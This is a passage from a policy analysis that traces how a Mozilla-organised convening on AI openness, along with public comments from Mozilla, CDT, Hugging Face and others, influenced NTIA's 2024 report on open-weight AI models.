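The argument about Chinese competition is strong against a rule that covers only American developers, because users could switch to an equally risky Chinese model. It is weaker against testing before release, because a company could still publish a model that passes.

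If Congress did want restrictions, it would face legal and practical problems that NTIA raised but did not resolve. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. It also remains unclear whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026) recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system include First Amendment protections without waiting for that question to be settled.

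## How far the convening shaped NTIA's report

NTIA's staff could have picked up the convening's ideas from its publications, from conversations with attendees, or from the comments attendees submitted. The comments are the easiest to trace, because NTIA's endnotes show which ones the staff used and for what.

### The comments and the joint letter

In a post on 25 March 2024, Mozilla promised that its comment to NTIA would highlight "key findings" from the convening. According to Basdevant and colleagues, the comments from Mozilla, CDT, Hugging Face and Meta all referred to the convening's work.

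In its summary of the comment, Mozilla says it described how openness varies across the AI stack and argued that openness helps competition, science and independent scrutiny. NTIA quotes the passage in which Mozilla responded to fears of "unknown unknown" security risks from open models by pointing out that much about AI's benefits was unknown too.

The signatories copied the joint letter to Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, and more than 20 other officials. In the letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), they argued that open models bring large benefits and that policy should rest on clear evidence of marginal risk. They said, for instance, that anyone who claims open models help disinformation campaigns should compare them with closed models such as DALL-E 3 and older tools such as Photoshop.

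The signatories conceded that openness could sometimes make risks worse. But they thought enforcing particular laws, such as those on civil rights and unfair trade, would work better than broad export controls on weights, which might be impractical and unconstitutional. They also wanted the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science to have a say in NTIA's report, alongside the national security agencies.

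The 23 organisations that signed did not mention the convening, though many of them knew about it. At least six had sent people to it: Mozilla, CDT, EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI, the Open Source Initiative and the Partnership on AI.

### What NTIA cited

NTIA does not name the convening in its report or cite the readouts or the framework paper. But 22 of the report's 286 endnotes cite at least one of the four comments that refer to the convening. NTIA relied even more on Sayash Kapoor and colleagues' paper on marginal risk, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

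| Document | Endnotes that cite it |
|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues' paper | 15 |
| CDT's comment | 12 |
| Hugging Face's comment | 8 |
| Mozilla's comment | 6 |
| Joint letter | 3 |
| Meta's comment | 2 |
| The convening's readouts and framework paper | 0 |

These counts are a rough guide, since one endnote may list more than a dozen comments to support a single sentence. All of NTIA's quotations from Mozilla's comment come from pages 10 to 13. Three concern competition, and the others concern marginal risk, uncertainty and the First Amendment. None of the quoted passages mentions the convening.

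The convening's publications came out early enough for NTIA to cite them. NTIA staff quoted a post by Federal Trade Commission staff dated 10 July 2024, seven weeks after the framework paper appeared and 20 days before NTIA published its report.

### Openness as a spectrum

NTIA wrote that developers can release models with varying levels of openness and can publish weights, code, data and documentation separately. This is close to the convening's main theme. Tiwari treated openness as a separate choice for each component, and Marda described gradients as one way to measure it.

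NTIA supports the point by quoting eight comments, including those of Google, Intel and the Future of Life Institute, but not Mozilla's. One of the eight is *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, from a policy group. In it, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) told NTIA that experts had "repeatedly explained" that models sit on a spectrum, so the idea was already familiar by March 2024.

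NTIA also cites an earlier source, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face. Solaiman distinguishes six levels of access:

1. Fully closed: outsiders cannot use the system.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer widens access over time.
3. Hosted: people use the system on the developer's own site.
4. Cloud-based or API: other programs can send it requests.
5. Downloadable: people can run it on their own machines.
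6. Fully open: the components are public too, including the training data.

More open releases let outsiders study a system more thoroughly but give the developer less control over misuse. When it discussed staged release, NTIA also quoted Solaiman's estimate that research into a system's social effects can take weeks, months or years.

Solaiman's scale mainly ranks systems by how much access outsiders have, while the convening's framework treats each component separately. NTIA's wording partly resembles both, but NTIA had already listed the components in its request for comment, before the convening met. The report did not address the wider question of whether and how regulations apply throughout the AI stack, which NTIA wrote was beyond the report's scope.

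### Marginal risk

Tiwari did not discuss marginal risk in the policy readout, so NTIA cannot have taken the idea from there. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford and Princeton, including Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, had made it central to a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*. Kapoor and colleagues then developed it into a method in a paper dated February 2024. The convening met on February 29, so the method did not come out of the meeting.

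Applied to fake intimate images, with facts from NTIA's report, the method works roughly like this:

1. Identify the threat: a student makes fake nude pictures of a classmate.
2. Assess the existing risk: people could already do this with photo-editing software, but realistic results took skill and time.
3. Assess the existing defences: websites can remove the pictures, and police can investigate.
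4. Look for evidence of marginal risk: an open image model makes realistic pictures at little or no cost, while the developer of a closed model can block such requests.
5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk: moderators and police struggle with the volume.
6. State the uncertainties: some people would have used a closed model anyway. The maker of the fake pictures of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 did so.

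In this case the method counts against open models, and NTIA cited the paper to support its finding that they had made the problem worse. NTIA also cited the paper for reasons to doubt other risks. For example, producing more disinformation may not help a campaign that cannot get people to see it.

According to NTIA, commenters generally agreed that marginal risk was the right approach. It quotes 17 comments on this, including Mozilla's, Microsoft's and the US Chamber of Commerce's. In a comment published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), Bommasani and colleagues asked NTIA to consider how much open models increase risk compared with closed models or "preexisting technologies like search engines". NTIA defines marginal risk in very similar terms.

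Some of this agreement probably arose because NTIA had asked for the comparison in its consultation. Meta (2024), for instance, arranged its comment under headings taken from NTIA's questions.

CDT, which attended the convening, may have influenced one detail of NTIA's test. Bommasani and colleagues compared open models with closed models and older technology, but NTIA added a comparison with AI models too small to meet the executive order's definition. CDT (2024) had asked for almost the same comparison, arguing that smaller models can carry similar risks and that their spread is much harder to control. NTIA quotes this passage, though only as one of the 17 comments. It also had its own reason to make the comparison, since the order limited its study to models above a certain size.

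### Monitoring before restricting

Tiwari took no position on restricting weights, so the readout did not contain NTIA's plan to collect and evaluate evidence before acting. Two commenters came closer to proposing that plan.

GitHub (2024) wrote that the consultation could support the "collection of information today" and help create a framework for deciding later whether policy measures were needed. That covers NTIA's first two steps. NTIA does not quote this passage but quotes another in which GitHub said monitoring could inform measures against the risks of public weights.

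The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security covered the third step. It did not want export controls on open models in 2024, but it thought models with biological capabilities were dangerous enough that the government should prepare such controls in advance. NTIA quotes this in an endnote about uncertainty, and its decision to keep the option of imposing restrictions later follows similar reasoning.

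GitHub had sent someone to the convening, so the discussion there may have influenced its comment. But NTIA also drew on much older work about planning under uncertainty. It cites *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, a 2013 paper by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in an environmental journal. In this approach, planners prepare several courses of action and decide beforehand which conditions should make them switch. For example, a city might raise its flood walls now and build a barrier only if the sea reaches a certain level. NTIA's indicators and thresholds work in much the same way.

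The readout overlaps more with NTIA's advice on audits, since Tiwari also wanted common standards that could become binding. But NTIA credits this advice to its own *AI Accountability Policy Report*, which it published in March 2024, the same month as the readout. That report had already recommended mandatory evaluations of high-risk AI and government guidelines for auditors.

### Competition and lock-in

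Mozilla's comment had its clearest effect on what NTIA wrote about competition. NTIA warned that companies might profit from open models "without necessarily reinvesting into the communities" that helped develop the technology. Its endnote quotes Mozilla on companies that benefit from open-source technology "without re-investing into the communities" behind it. The wording is so close that NTIA's staff very probably took it from the comment.

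Mozilla supported openness but also warned about it. It cited *Open (For Business)* (2023), in which David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argue that large companies can use openness to strengthen their own position. NTIA quotes the same paper. Mozilla therefore helped bring the argument to NTIA's attention, but the argument predated the convening.

NTIA also quoted Mozilla on lock-in, which makes it costly for a customer to leave a supplier. If a start-up builds a legal research tool around one company's API and that company raises its prices or closes the start-up's account, the start-up may have to rebuild the tool around another model. A start-up with its own copy of an open model can keep using it and move to another cloud provider. NTIA explained the problem in similar terms in the endnote and listed lower switching costs as a possible benefit of open weights.

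The readout, Mozilla's comment and NTIA's report agree on this point, since Tiwari also expected openness to make buyers less dependent on a single supplier. Of the four ideas, this one is the most likely to reflect the convening's influence. But Mozilla had worried about dominant suppliers since its early efforts to bring competition to the browser market, so it did not need the convening to raise the subject. NTIA had asked about competition in its request for comment, and the investment firm a16z and Engine, a group that represents start-ups, also told the agency that open models help smaller companies compete.

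The third Mozilla passage that NTIA quoted on competition is about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same few models. If every large employer screened applications with one model, a person it wrongly rejected might not find work anywhere. Mozilla added that concentrating research in a few laboratories could worsen the problem and discourage new lines of research. NTIA also cited CDT on the subject, but took its definition from a paper that Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published several years before the convening.

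### People with several roles

Many convening participants also worked on other documents that reached NTIA. Kapoor, the clearest example, attended the convening, signed the joint letter and led the paper that NTIA cites in 15 endnotes. NTIA also cites *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), which he wrote with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, to support its view that measures aimed at how AI is used may work better than restrictions on weights. The convening's framework paper makes a similar argument, but NTIA credits Narayanan and Kapoor, whose paper came out two months earlier.

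The three reviewers of the policy readout had other roles as well:

- Kevin Klyman co-wrote the paper on marginal risk and signed the joint letter.
- Stefano Maffulli also co-wrote the paper. The Open Source Initiative, which he ran, signed the letter and filed its own comment. In Open Source Initiative's *OSI's responds to NTIA on widely available AI models*, the organisation asked NTIA to take account of its work on a definition of open-source AI. NTIA cites its older definition of open-source software, but not the comment.
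- Madhulika Srikumar worked at the Partnership on AI, which signed the letter and filed a comment. NTIA cites the comment twice, once on marginal risk and once on the difficulty of recalling or monitoring released weights.

The convening brought together people whose work NTIA was using, but these connections do not show that the meeting changed what those people told NTIA. Klyman, Maffulli and Kapoor had already set out their approach to marginal risk in the paper, and their organisations would probably have taken part in the consultation anyway.

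Davidson had a connection with Mozilla too, having led its global policy work before joining the Biden administration. He probably knew Mozilla's views on openness and some of the people who held them. But his old job is not evidence that he read the readout or steered NTIA's staff towards Mozilla's position. NTIA's report also departs from that position, most obviously by keeping the option of restricting weights.

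### Influence without citations

Officials do not cite everything that influences them, and NTIA drew on discussions with stakeholders as well as written comments. Someone who attended the convening could have described it to NTIA's staff, or a staff member could have read the policy readout and found it useful.

The convening may also have improved the comments. Participants spent a day in discussion with people who disagreed with them, which could have helped them anticipate objections. If the convening improved CDT's comment, the one NTIA cited most, it would have influenced NTIA's report even if none of the agency's staff had heard of it.

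Both possibilities are plausible, but neither is needed to explain what NTIA wrote. Informal influence would be easier to detect if the report contained an idea from the convening that was missing from NTIA's own questions, earlier research and other organisations' comments. None of the four ideas fits that description. The convening's most distinctive work, its detailed account of openness across the AI stack, had little visible effect on the report.

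Mozilla did not credit the convening with shaping the report. In *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, published the same week as the report, Mozilla quoted its own comment and wrote that NTIA had "heard these concerns". It praised NTIA for recognising the spectrum of openness and focusing on marginal risk, but did not mention the convening. Mozilla still considered the meeting useful in policy work. In October, it linked to its post about the convening in its submission to a government consultation on reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI (Mozilla, 2024).
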